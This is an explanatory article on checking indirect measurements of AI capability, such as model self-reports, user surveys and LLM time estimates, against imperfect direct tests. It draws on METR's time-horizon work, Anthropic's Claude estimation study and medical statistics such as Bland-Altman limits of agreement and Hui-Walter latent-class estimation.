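# Checking indirect measurements of AI systems against direct ones when neither is certain

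## Direct and indirect measures of an AI system, and why both can be wrong

Claims about what an AI system can do often rest on indirect measurement. For example, a developer asks a model whether it can do a job, or a company asks its engineers how much faster the model makes them. A direct test checks such a claim by giving the system the job and examining the result. Direct tests also contain errors, some of them large, so a disagreement between the claim and the test result does not by itself show that the claim is wrong. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1980, because many diseases have no perfect test.

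There are at least five ways to investigate whether a given model can complete coding tasks that take a person an hour.

- Run the tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this with more than a hundred software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure: staff connect the model to tools, launch six independent runs on each task, and review by hand the runs that look like cheating.
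- Ask the model, before it attempts the tasks or afterwards.
- Ask its users. Between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers about what AI tools did for their work.
- Have another model estimate the answer from records of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took the code changes that 41 core contributors had merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository and asked language models how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI.
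- Infer the answer from a related benchmark, that is, from the score on some other fixed set of tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises forecasters who extrapolate METR's results in this way from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Even without errors, these methods would not all measure the same quantity. Epoch's judges estimate hours of labour and METR's respondents estimate a change in their own output, but the question was about completing tasks.

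### The target quantity

The target quantity is the property one wants to know, and it needs to be stated exactly before any comparison can start. The phrase "can complete" is too vague to serve as a target. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would be misleading to say that the model can do half of these tasks or that it has an even chance at each. A usable target would be the share of attempts that end in a correct solution on a specified set of tasks, with the tools and compute limit also specified.

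METR measures a task's length in hours by timing skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but little context for the task. Someone who already knows the codebase would often finish sooner, and METR accepts that its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs in ordinary work.

Two numbers can seem contradictory only because they measure different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation in which staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, benchmark scores for the company's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The first number measures one person's work and the second measures a whole company's progress, so they don't contradict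 each other.

### Directness is a matter of degree

A direct measure comes from observing the system do what is being measured, under stated conditions. An indirect measure is inferred from something else, such as a statement, an estimate or a related score. For the one-hour question, running the tasks is direct and the other four methods are indirect.

A self-report is a statement about AI capability or its effects by the model itself or by the people who use or build it. A model's self-report is text from the system under test, and training shapes how confident that text sounds. A person's self-report relies on memory, and often on a guess about how the same work would have gone without AI. Such guesses usually concern uplift, the factor by which access to AI changes a person's speed or the value of their work. Speed and value can change by different amounts. METR gives the example of a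 researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

Whether a measure is direct depends on the target. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's headline figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. This figure directly measures performance on METR's tasks, but using it to measure performance in paid programming requires an inference from self-contained, automatically scored tasks to work that has neither feature. That inference is risky because METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economic labour and found that agents did worse on the messier ones.

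OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to paid work. It reports that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, though OpenAI presents both the success rates and the task lengths as estimates. Naam takes the company's data as evidence that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He may well be right, but he is comparing estimated results on the relevant tasks with observed results on more convenient ones, and either could be wrong.

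Open-ended work makes the distinction between direct and indirect measures even less clear. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Although the models did the work being measured, the score was still a matter of opinion.

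If the target is something as broad as "coding ability", no measure is fully direct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, because a benchmark measures an abstract concept that has no definite metric. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept they measured or did not define it.

### A simple model of error

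One equation covers most of what can go wrong with a measure, direct or indirect:

measurement = constant + slope × true value + random error

If T is the true percentage of one-hour tasks that a model completes, and X is the percentage that a method returns, then X = a + bT + e. A perfect method would have a = 0, b = 1 and e = 0.

Random error, e, varies from one measurement to the next, and averaging n independent repeats shrinks its typical size by a factor of √n. Bias is error in the same direction each time, so it does not average out. At a true value T, the bias equals a + (b − 1)T, so it differs between weak and strong models unless the slope b is exactly 1.

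Which errors count as random depends on what is repeated. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample at random many times and recomputing the horizon each time. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks happened to be in the suite, and more runs on the same tasks would not remove it. The interval's width matters little for the one-hour question, because the whole interval lies above an hour. But the interval covers only random error. METR says in the same note that different conventions for timing the humans could shift the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and resampling would not reveal such a shift.

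Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that repeats when the measurement is repeated. In the simple model it is

reliability = b² Var(T) / (b² Var(T) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Reliability thus belongs to a measure and a group of systems together. Suppose the slope is 1 and the random error has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 percentage points. Among models whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. Among close rivals with a standard deviation of 5 points it is 25/50, or 0.5, although nobody has touched the test.

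Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the target quantity and not something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, associates systematic error with validity and random error with reliability. A measure can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. For example, four models might truly complete 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the one-hour tasks but report success rates of 60, 70, 80 and 90% every time they are asked. The random error is zero and the reliability is 1, but every answer is too high, by 40 points for the weakest model and 10 for the strongest. (Each answer equals a constant of 50 plus the true rate times a slope of one half.) The answers rank the models correctly, so they could be used to pick the best model but not to decide whether it is good enough.

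A worse case does not fit the simple equation. Suppose a model rates a task as easy whenever its instructions are short. Its ratings would also repeat perfectly, because the instructions stay the same, so high reliability would be no evidence that the ratings track success.

Direct tests can also be wrong in a repeatable way. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical fitting behind its published time horizons. Rerunning the old analysis on the same data would have reproduced the mistake.

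### Ground truth and the gold standard

One standard way to check a measure's validity is to compare it with an outside criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, lists this as criterion validity. The check depends on how accurate the criterion is. Ground truth is a value treated as free of error and used to score other measures. In machine learning, the term commonly covers answer keys and human labels, including some with known mistakes. Most so-called ground truth about AI capability is an imperfect reference, which is a comparison measure known or suspected to contain error.

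A familiar example comes from medicine, where a "gold standard" test is the best one available under reasonable conditions but can still be wrong. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) shows with a small calculation what happens when researchers forget that the gold standard can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 200 people have a disease. The gold standard detects 80 of the 100 and gives no false positives. A new, better test detects 95 of them, also with no false positives.

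Researchers then score the new test against the gold standard. The gold standard classifies 80 people as sick, and the new test detects 76 of them, which gives the correct detection rate of 95%. The gold standard classifies the other 120 as healthy, but 20 of them are sick, and the new test detects 19 of those 20. These 19 count as false alarms, so the new test appears to clear only 101 of 120 healthy people, or 84%, when it actually clears all 100 who are healthy. Researchers might well reject the new test because of cases where it was right and the gold standard was wrong.

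Something similar happened with tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The gold standard is to grow the bacteria from a patient's sample. Researchers discarded a blood test called ELISA after it correctly cleared only 73% of patients without the disease, as judged by culture. Lim and colleagues reanalysed the data without assuming that culture detects every case. They estimated that culture finds only about 62% of true cases, and that ELISA correctly clears about 95% of patients without the disease.

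The same arithmetic applies to the coding question. Here the gold standard is an automatic grader, and the new test is the model's own statement that it solved a task. If the grader rejects a fifth of correct solutions, a model that reports its successes accurately will appear to overstate them, because the grader has marked some of them as failures.

### Different in form, independent in error

A second measure helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly passes 20% of failed attempts, and so does a second check. If their errors are independent, only 4% of failed attempts will pass both. But if both pass any program that runs without crashing, they will wrongly pass the same 20%, and adding the second check will make people more confident in the results without catching any more errors.

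Two measures can look different and still fail on the same cases. Lim and colleagues advise choosing tests that rest on different biology, and warn about pairing culture with PCR, a method that detects an organism's genetic material. The procedures differ, but both depend on finding the organism, so they may tend to succeed and fail on the same patients. With AI, one might ask a model whether it finished a task, have a second model read the transcript, and ask the user. If the first model wrote a confident summary of a broken program, and neither the second model nor the user ran the code, all three answers may rest on that summary. On the other hand, two test suites that separate engineers wrote from the same specification look alike but may well fail in different places.

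### Why people use indirect measures at all

The most obvious reason to use an indirect measure, such as a survey, is cost. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes one to two weeks, after METR has already paid people to do the tasks so it can time them. Measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would take much more work, because METR estimates that it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A survey takes less time and money, covers many kinds of work at once, and can include qualitative questions that no benchmark covers.

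Some quantities are also hard to test directly. A person can't do the same job for the first time both with and without AI, so uplift for a single piece of work is always partly a guess. Researchers get around this by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the averages. But METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50% of the developers in its experiment were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

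Other capabilities lack suitable tests. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 public benchmark questions that found none covering evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Sometimes a direct measurement exists but outsiders cannot see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but the public has only METR's description of much of the evidence behind them.

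## Statistics for comparing two measures

Researchers who have an indirect and a direct measurement for each task in a set need to summarise how well the two match. No single number is enough, because two measures can rank the tasks identically and still differ by a large factor on every task. In the following example, a professional has timed four tasks, and two models have estimated how long each would take a person. We assume for now that the timings are exact.

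| Timed length (hours) | Doubling model's estimate | Compressing model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 5.7 |

### Correlation is not agreement

The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation, r, which is calculated from the pairs of values and ranges from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on any rising straight line, but the two measures agree only if the points lie on the line where both values are equal. A model that always reports double the correct value therefore gets a correlation of 1. Altman and Bland likewise note in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* that doubling every value from one method leaves the correlation unchanged.

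The Spearman rank correlation replaces each value with its rank before doing the same calculation. The compressing model puts the tasks in the correct order, so its rank correlation is 1, but its estimate is twice the true length for the shortest task and 29% too short for the longest. Its Pearson correlation is 0.99 for the raw values and exactly 1 for their logarithms. The estimates would be fine for picking out the longest task but misleading for judging how much longer it is than the shortest, because the estimated ratio is less than three and the true ratio is eight.

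The standard critique of correlation comes from medicine. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compares two meters that record how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 colleagues and relatives had a correlation of 0.94, yet the two meters differed by up to about 80 litres per minute on the same person, when most readings were between 250 and 650. The correlation was highly significant, but that is only evidence that the measures are related, and Bland and Altman write that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were not.

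### Differences and limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences instead. For each item, subtract one measurement from the other and plot the difference against the average of the two. Then calculate the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation of the differences, s. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them will lie between the limits of agreement:

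d ± 1.96 × s

The mean difference estimates the bias of one measure relative to the other, and the limits show how far apart the two are likely to be on a single item. For the breathing meters, the mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the limits were about −80 and +76, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. For a new oxygen monitor compared with an older one, the limits were −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points, and they were happy for the new monitor to replace the old. How wide the limits can acceptably be depends on the decision at hand, and Bland and Altman recommend settling this before collecting the data.

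Logarithms make more sense for durations, because an error of an hour is trivial for a week-long task but serious for a ten-minute one. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so converting the limits back expresses them as ratios. In one of Bland and Altman's examples, about 95% of readings from one heart measurement lay between 0.80 and 1.27 times the readings from another.

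On this scale, the doubling model has an average ratio of 2, and both limits are also 2. The disagreement is all bias, so halving every estimate would remove it. The compressing model has an average ratio of 1.19 and limits of 0.49 and 2.86 (four tasks are far too few for real use, but the arithmetic is the same). On the plot, its four points fall on a straight line that slopes downwards, so the error is predictable from the length of the task. The limits alone do not distinguish this pattern from random scatter.

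A plot can slope without compression. The differences tend to rise or fall with the average whenever one measure has a larger variance than the other, and extra random error in one measure alone can cause this difference in variance. Distinguishing compression from random error requires repeated measurements.

Repeats also show how consistent each measure is. If the direct test gives erratic results, even a perfect indirect measure will differ from it, so the limits should be read alongside each measure's repeatability. Bland and Altman took two readings per person with each meter. The differences between repeat readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres per minute for one meter and 28.2 for the other. If this variation between repeats were the only source of disagreement, differences between the meters would have a standard deviation of about 25, but it was 38.8. The meters also seem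 to have differed for particular people in ways that averaging more readings would not remove, although 17 people is a small sample for such a conclusion.

This method does not show which measure is wrong. A mean ratio of 2 could arise because the estimates are double the true durations or the timings are half of them.

### Fitting a line when both measures contain error

It is tempting to fit a regression line to the plot of one measure against the other and read off the constant and slope of the error model. A constant of 0 and a slope of 1 would then mean no bias at any length. Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest squared vertical distances to the points, which amounts to assuming that the horizontal measure is exact. If that measure has random error, independent of the true values and of the other measure's error, then on average

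fitted slope = true slope × reliability of the horizontal measure

The slope flattens because very long recorded times tend to be too long, so even an accurate estimator will tend to give those tasks lower values. The opposite happens to tasks with very short recorded times. Error in the vertical measure makes the slope less certain but does not flatten it.

Suppose estimates and recorded times have the same spread on a log scale and a correlation of 0.5. With recorded time on the horizontal axis, the fitted slope is 0.5, and the estimates look compressed. Swapping the axes gives the same slope, but now the recorded times look compressed.

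This problem has occurred in research on project budgets. In *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham found that studies which defined a project's size by its actual cost reported larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while studies that used the estimated cost reported smaller overruns or no change. Jørgensen et al. argue that the pattern is partly a statistical artefact.

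Deming regression allows for error in both measures. It minimises distances in both directions, weighted by the ratio of the two error variances, which the analyst has to supply. In the example above, it gives a slope of 1 if the errors have equal variance, 0.61 if the errors in the estimates have four times the variance of the errors in the recorded times, and 1.65 if they have a quarter of the variance. The same data can therefore indicate compression or its opposite, depending on the assumed ratio, which cannot be checked against those data. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeated measurements from which to estimate the ratio, so it ran the regression with ratios from 0.25 to 4 and treated the results only as a test of sensitivity.

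Passing–Bablok regression fits a line whose slope is an adjusted median of the slopes between all pairs of points, so a few outliers have little effect. *Robust Regression Techniques for Multiple Method Comparison and Transformation* reports that guidelines and reviews recommend it where outliers are a concern. However, according to *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, it assumes that the relationship is linear and that the two measures' errors have the same type of distribution and a constant ratio of variances.

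Neither method describes how widely the data scatter around the fitted line. The line can have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0 even when the two measures differ by hours on most tasks, so limits of agreement are still needed.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Random error in either measure also pulls the correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman, who gave his name to the rank correlation, published a correction for this in 1904:

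true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a model rates how likely it is to succeed at each task, and a researcher compares the ratings with scores from a single attempt at each. The ratings barely change when the researcher asks again, so their reliability is 0.9. Scores from single attempts vary more, so their reliability is only 0.4. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.50. This estimates how strongly the ratings and scores would correlate without random error in either. For predicting the outcome of a single attempt from the actual ratings, the relevant correlation is still 0.30.

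The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities are. Underestimating a reliability inflates the corrected value, which would be 0.41 if the attempts really had a reliability of 0.6. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this. It compares the correlations between psychometric scales in language models' answers with those in people's answers, and corrects only the human ones. When the researchers applied the correction to 16 short subscales instead of the full scales, the reliability estimates were too low, so the correction raised the human correlations too much and made the models' correlations look weaker by comparison.

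Spearman's formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are independent. If the same cause affects both, the observed correlation may already be too high, and dividing it by a number below 1 raises it further. The result can even be an impossible correlation above 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.50 with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 1.12. A value above 1 indicates sampling error or a false assumption, but the assumptions can also be false when the value is below 1.

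### Noise ceilings

A perfect predictor would have a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1 with the thing it predicts. Putting these into Spearman's formula gives the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach:

noise ceiling = √(reliability of the measure being predicted)

For the single attempts, which have a reliability of 0.4, the highest achievable correlation is 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.30 is about half of that, so it would be unfair to judge it against 1.

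*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates such a ceiling for datasets of subjective ratings, like listeners' opinions of speech quality, and allows some items to have noisier ratings than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between one round of ratings and a repeat of it, and Cumlin uses this to check the estimate.

The ceiling and human performance are different benchmarks, though they are easy to confuse. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) scores second-language speakers' fluency against the consensus of 80 raters. The consensus has a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. One trained rater typically reaches only about 0.62. An automated scorer with a correlation of 0.8 would beat a typical rater but fall well short of the ceiling. *How Humans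 and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both benchmarks from the same ratings. It measures a typical rater's performance by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and bases the stricter ceiling on the reliability of the average rating.

A noise ceiling accounts only for random error. If an automatic grader rejects the same correct solutions every time, the ceiling may be close to 1, but a model that predicted its real successes perfectly would still score below it.

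### How the sample affects the result

Like reliability, correlation depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose a model's time estimates are unbiased, with random errors that are typically a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a log scale). If the tasks' true lengths typically vary by a factor of 1.4, the estimates will correlate with them at 0.45 on the log scale. The correlation rises to 0.71 if the lengths vary by a factor of two, and to 0.89 if they vary by a factor of four. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, and the limits of agreement would be the same.

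In Bland and Altman's data, for example, the correlation between the meters was 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, but 0.94 for everyone together. They note that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both halves of the sample than they do overall.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same thing for reliability statistics. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judge short science answers against checklists of ten claims, and built the answers so that the correct verdicts were known exactly. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu calculated KR-20, a coefficient that rises when the items on a checklist tend to rank the answers the same way. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Someone who took KR-20 as the judge's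 reliability would therefore give a judge that made no errors the same mediocre score of 0.52.

Zhu then simulated sets of answers that differed in how much their quality varied, keeping the rate of wrong verdicts at the model's actual 4.72%. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for answers of uniform quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. KR-20 also does not show the direction of the errors. The model was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer but rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the sample's scores beside any reliability coefficient, and using correct labels to calculate how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims.

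### Anthropic's check of Claude's time estimates

Anthropic's validation of time estimates by its Claude models relied mainly on correlations. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate two durations for each. One was the time a professional would need for the work without AI, and the other was the time the user spent on it with Claude. The ratio of the two gave an average time saving of about 80%. (METR later adopted this ratio for a transcript study.)

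Tamkin and McCrory first tested whether Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI depended on the wording of the prompt. They ran 1,800 conversations through each of several versions, with wordings such as "employee with appropriate skills" and "skilled professional". The log-scale correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the estimates are reliable across wordings, but Claude could still make the same mistake with every wording, for example by assuming that a long conversation means a long job.

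They then made an outside comparison with software tickets (written requests for a fix or a feature) from open-source projects. Each ticket had a developer's estimate and a tracked completion time. The correlations with tracked time on 1,000 tickets were as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation | Log-scale Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
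| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten example tickets with times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory conclude that Claude's estimates are "only slightly worse" than the developers' own, which is a fair description of the rank correlations. With 1,000 tickets, each rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gap of 0.06 is not much larger than chance could produce. The log-scale correlations differ more. Their squares give the share of the variation in tracked time that a straight line through the estimates accounts for, which is 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude. The developers may have been much better at spotting the very short and very long tickets, which would affect the ranks less because ranks ignore how far apart the tickets are.

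Claude's estimates were also compressed, meaning they were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones. Any imperfect estimator would show some of this when tickets are grouped by tracked time, because ordinary regression flattens slopes. Tamkin and McCrory found more compression in Claude's estimates than in the developers', but a lower correlation produces a flatter slope by itself. If both sets of estimates had the same spread as the tracked times, the slopes would be 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude. The published correlations alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the extra compression comes from a tendency of Claude's to compress and how much from weaker prediction.

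Claude was also more prone to overestimate in general, which matters more for the headline result. If its estimates of time without AI were double the true times and its estimates of time with AI were right, a reported saving of 80% would actually be 60%. Correlations cannot rule this out, because doubling every estimate leaves them unchanged. Limits of agreement on a log scale would measure the overestimation directly for the tickets, but Tamkin and McCrory report correlations instead. The tickets also cannot be used to check Claude's estimates of the time users spent with AI.

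The comparison with developers was also unequal. Claude saw only a ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the codebase and had seen how long similar work took. Claude might well have done better with the same information, so the gap may partly reflect missing information rather than skill at estimating. The tickets also differed from the main study, in which Claude read a whole conversation containing the finished work and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering. For the tickets, the prompt asked for a number with no explanation. The check may therefore understate how well Claude estimates from transcripts of software work. Whether it does equally well on legal or teaching tasks is unknown, and Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they lack real-world data to validate those estimates.

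Tracked time is an imperfect reference because developers may log their hours from memory, round them, or leave a timer running over lunch. Alhamed and Storer (2022), in *JOSSE*, describe a public dataset of open-source tickets with recorded effort, which they put through six quality-refinement procedures before release. Anthropic does not name its dataset, which may be a different one, but such records probably need cleaning too.

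Nobody has published the reliability of Anthropic's tracked times, but the noise ceiling gives a lower bound. The developers reached a log-scale correlation of 0.67, so if their errors were independent of the tracking errors, the reliability of tracked time must be at least 0.67², or 0.45. Correcting Claude's correlation of 0.46 for tracking error would then raise it to at most 0.46 / 0.67, or 0.69. The correction would raise the developers' correlation by the same proportion, so noisy tracking cannot explain why Claude did worse.

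However, it is doubtful that the developers' logs are independent of their estimates. A developer who estimated four hours may log four hours because that was the plan, or may let the work expand to fill the time. Claude's estimates could not have influenced the logs this way. If many developers did this, part of their 0.67 comes from the effect of their estimates on the logs, and the true gap between them and Claude is smaller than it looks.

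## Estimating each measure's error without a known truth

The statistics above show how far apart two measures are, but not which one is wrong. Researchers can sometimes estimate each measure's error without knowing the right answers. This requires either a third measure or a second group of tasks, along with some assumptions about the errors. Most of the methods come from medicine, and they are simplest for yes-or-no measures.

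### Sensitivity, specificity and conditional independence

Suppose we want to know which tasks in a set are within a model's reach, meaning that the model would complete them in more than half of many attempts. One measure is the model's self-report, a yes or no that it gives before starting. The other is a test, in which the model attempts the task once and an automatic grader marks the result. The model may fail the test on a task within its reach because the attempt was unlucky or the grader rejected a correct solution.

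Two numbers describe the errors of a yes/no measure. Sensitivity is the share of tasks the model can do that get a yes, and specificity is the share of tasks it can't do that get a no. A self-report with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 gives a wrong no for 10% of the tasks the model can do and a wrong yes for 40% of those it can't. If the model answered at random, the two numbers would add up to 1. Their sum minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, is therefore a rough guide to how informative a measure is, and it is 0.5 for this self-report.

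Most of the methods below also assume conditional independence, which means that for tasks with the same true status, an error by one measure doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.85 and the other measure has a sensitivity of 0.90, both should return a yes on 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of the tasks within reach. The measures will still correlate across the whole set, because both return a yes more often when a task is within reach. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, consider the assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

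### Why two measures on one set of tasks are not enough

Two yes/no measures sort the tasks into four cells: yes on both, yes on the self-report only, yes on the test only, and yes on neither. The four shares add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. But five quantities are unknown: the share of tasks truly within reach, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure.

The problem remains even if we simplify it a great deal. Suppose we somehow know that half the tasks are within reach, that each measure errs equally often in both directions, and that the errors are independent. Each measure then has a single accuracy, which we can call A for the self-report and B for the test, and

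agreement = A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

If the two measures agree on 74% of tasks, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, with both right on 72% of tasks and both wrong on 2%. They could also be 100% and 74%, or about 84.6% each. All of these pairs produce the same table, with 37% of tasks in each of the two cells where the measures agree and 13% in each of the other two. Swapping the accuracies also leaves the table unchanged, so we can't tell which measure is better. Adding more tasks would make the 74% more precise but wouldn't help us choose between these pairs.

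The table does rule out an accuracy below 74% for either measure if both do better than chance, since 74% is the accuracy of one measure when the other is perfect. But this limit depends on the simplifying assumptions. If the errors are dependent, two measures that are each 70% accurate could also agree on 74% of tasks.

A common approach is to treat one measure as the truth. If the self-report is actually 90% accurate and the test is 80% accurate, scoring the self-report against the test will make it look 74% accurate. This counts the worse measure's errors against the better one, as happened with the blood test for melioidosis.

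### A second group of tasks

Hui and Walter showed that two measures are enough if we apply them to two groups with different true shares. Each group provides three free numbers, six in total. If the sensitivities and specificities are the same in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its true share, so there are also six unknowns.

For example, suppose the self-report has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The model can do 80% of the tasks in an easy group and 30% in a hard group. If the two measures' errors are independent and there is no sampling error, the results are as follows.

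| Result | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.6160 | 0.2435 |
| Self-report only | 0.1840 | 0.3065 |
| Test only | 0.0740 | 0.0465 |
| Neither | 0.1260 | 0.4035 |

Now suppose we have only this table. Hui and Walter give a formula for each unknown, but the algebra is easier to follow in steps.

1. Add up each measure's yes answers. The self-report has yes rates of 0.80 and 0.55, and the test has 0.69 and 0.29. A yes rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × true share, so the specificity cancels when we subtract one group's rate from the other's. If d is the difference between the true shares, then J × d is 0.25 for the self-report and 0.40 for the test.
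2. For each group, subtract the product of the two yes rates from the share with two yeses. This leaves 0.616 − 0.80 × 0.69 = 0.064 for the easy group and 0.2435 − 0.55 × 0.29 = 0.084 for the hard group. If the errors are independent, each remainder equals the product of the two J values times (true share) × (1 − true share).
3. From the first step, the product of the two J values is 0.25 × 0.40 / d², or 0.1 / d². Substituting this into the second step gives (true share) × (1 − true share) = 0.64d² for the easy group and 0.84d² for the hard group. Because the shares differ by d, these equations reduce to 4d² = 1, so d is either 0.5 or −0.5.
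4. Taking d = 0.5 gives true shares of 0.8 and 0.3, and J values of 0.5 and 0.8. The self-report's yes rate in the hard group is 0.55, of which 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 comes from the second term in the formula for yes rates. The remaining 0.40 is 1 − specificity, so its specificity is 0.60 and its sensitivity is 0.90. The same calculation for the test gives 0.95 and 0.85.

The other solution, d = −0.5, is a mirror image that fits the table just as well. The true shares become 0.2 and 0.7, so the easy group is now the harder one. The self-report has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.10, and the test has 0.05 and 0.15. Both measures return a yes more often on tasks the model can't do than on tasks it can. Hui and Walter exclude this solution by requiring the standard test to have a positive J, meaning it does better than chance.

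The assumption that J is positive can be false for AI measures. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, using three prompts and two sets of questions. In seven of the 42 settings, the model accepted correct answers no more often than incorrect ones. All seven involved the harder questions and a prompt without the reference answer. A method that assumes a positive J can't find the right solution in such cases.

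Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results for 555 people from a study in a school district and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by culture, and found that the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these figures, especially given that two skin tests have related bases. The agreement supports only the estimated rates of missed cases, though, because everyone in the earlier study had the disease.

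When the groups are as different as these, a cruder method gives nearly the same estimates. Hui and Walter also treated the Mantoux test as perfect, and estimated the Tine test's false positive rate from the school group and its rate of missed cases from the sanatorium. The results were 1.7% and 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from the full model. For an AI system, one could similarly include some tasks that are almost certainly beyond it and count how often it answers that it can do them. But a model that answers correctly about impossible tasks may still be overconfident about tasks that are only slightly too hard for it.

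### Three or more measures

A third measure makes the second group unnecessary. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the count for a single group:

| Number of yes/no measures | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

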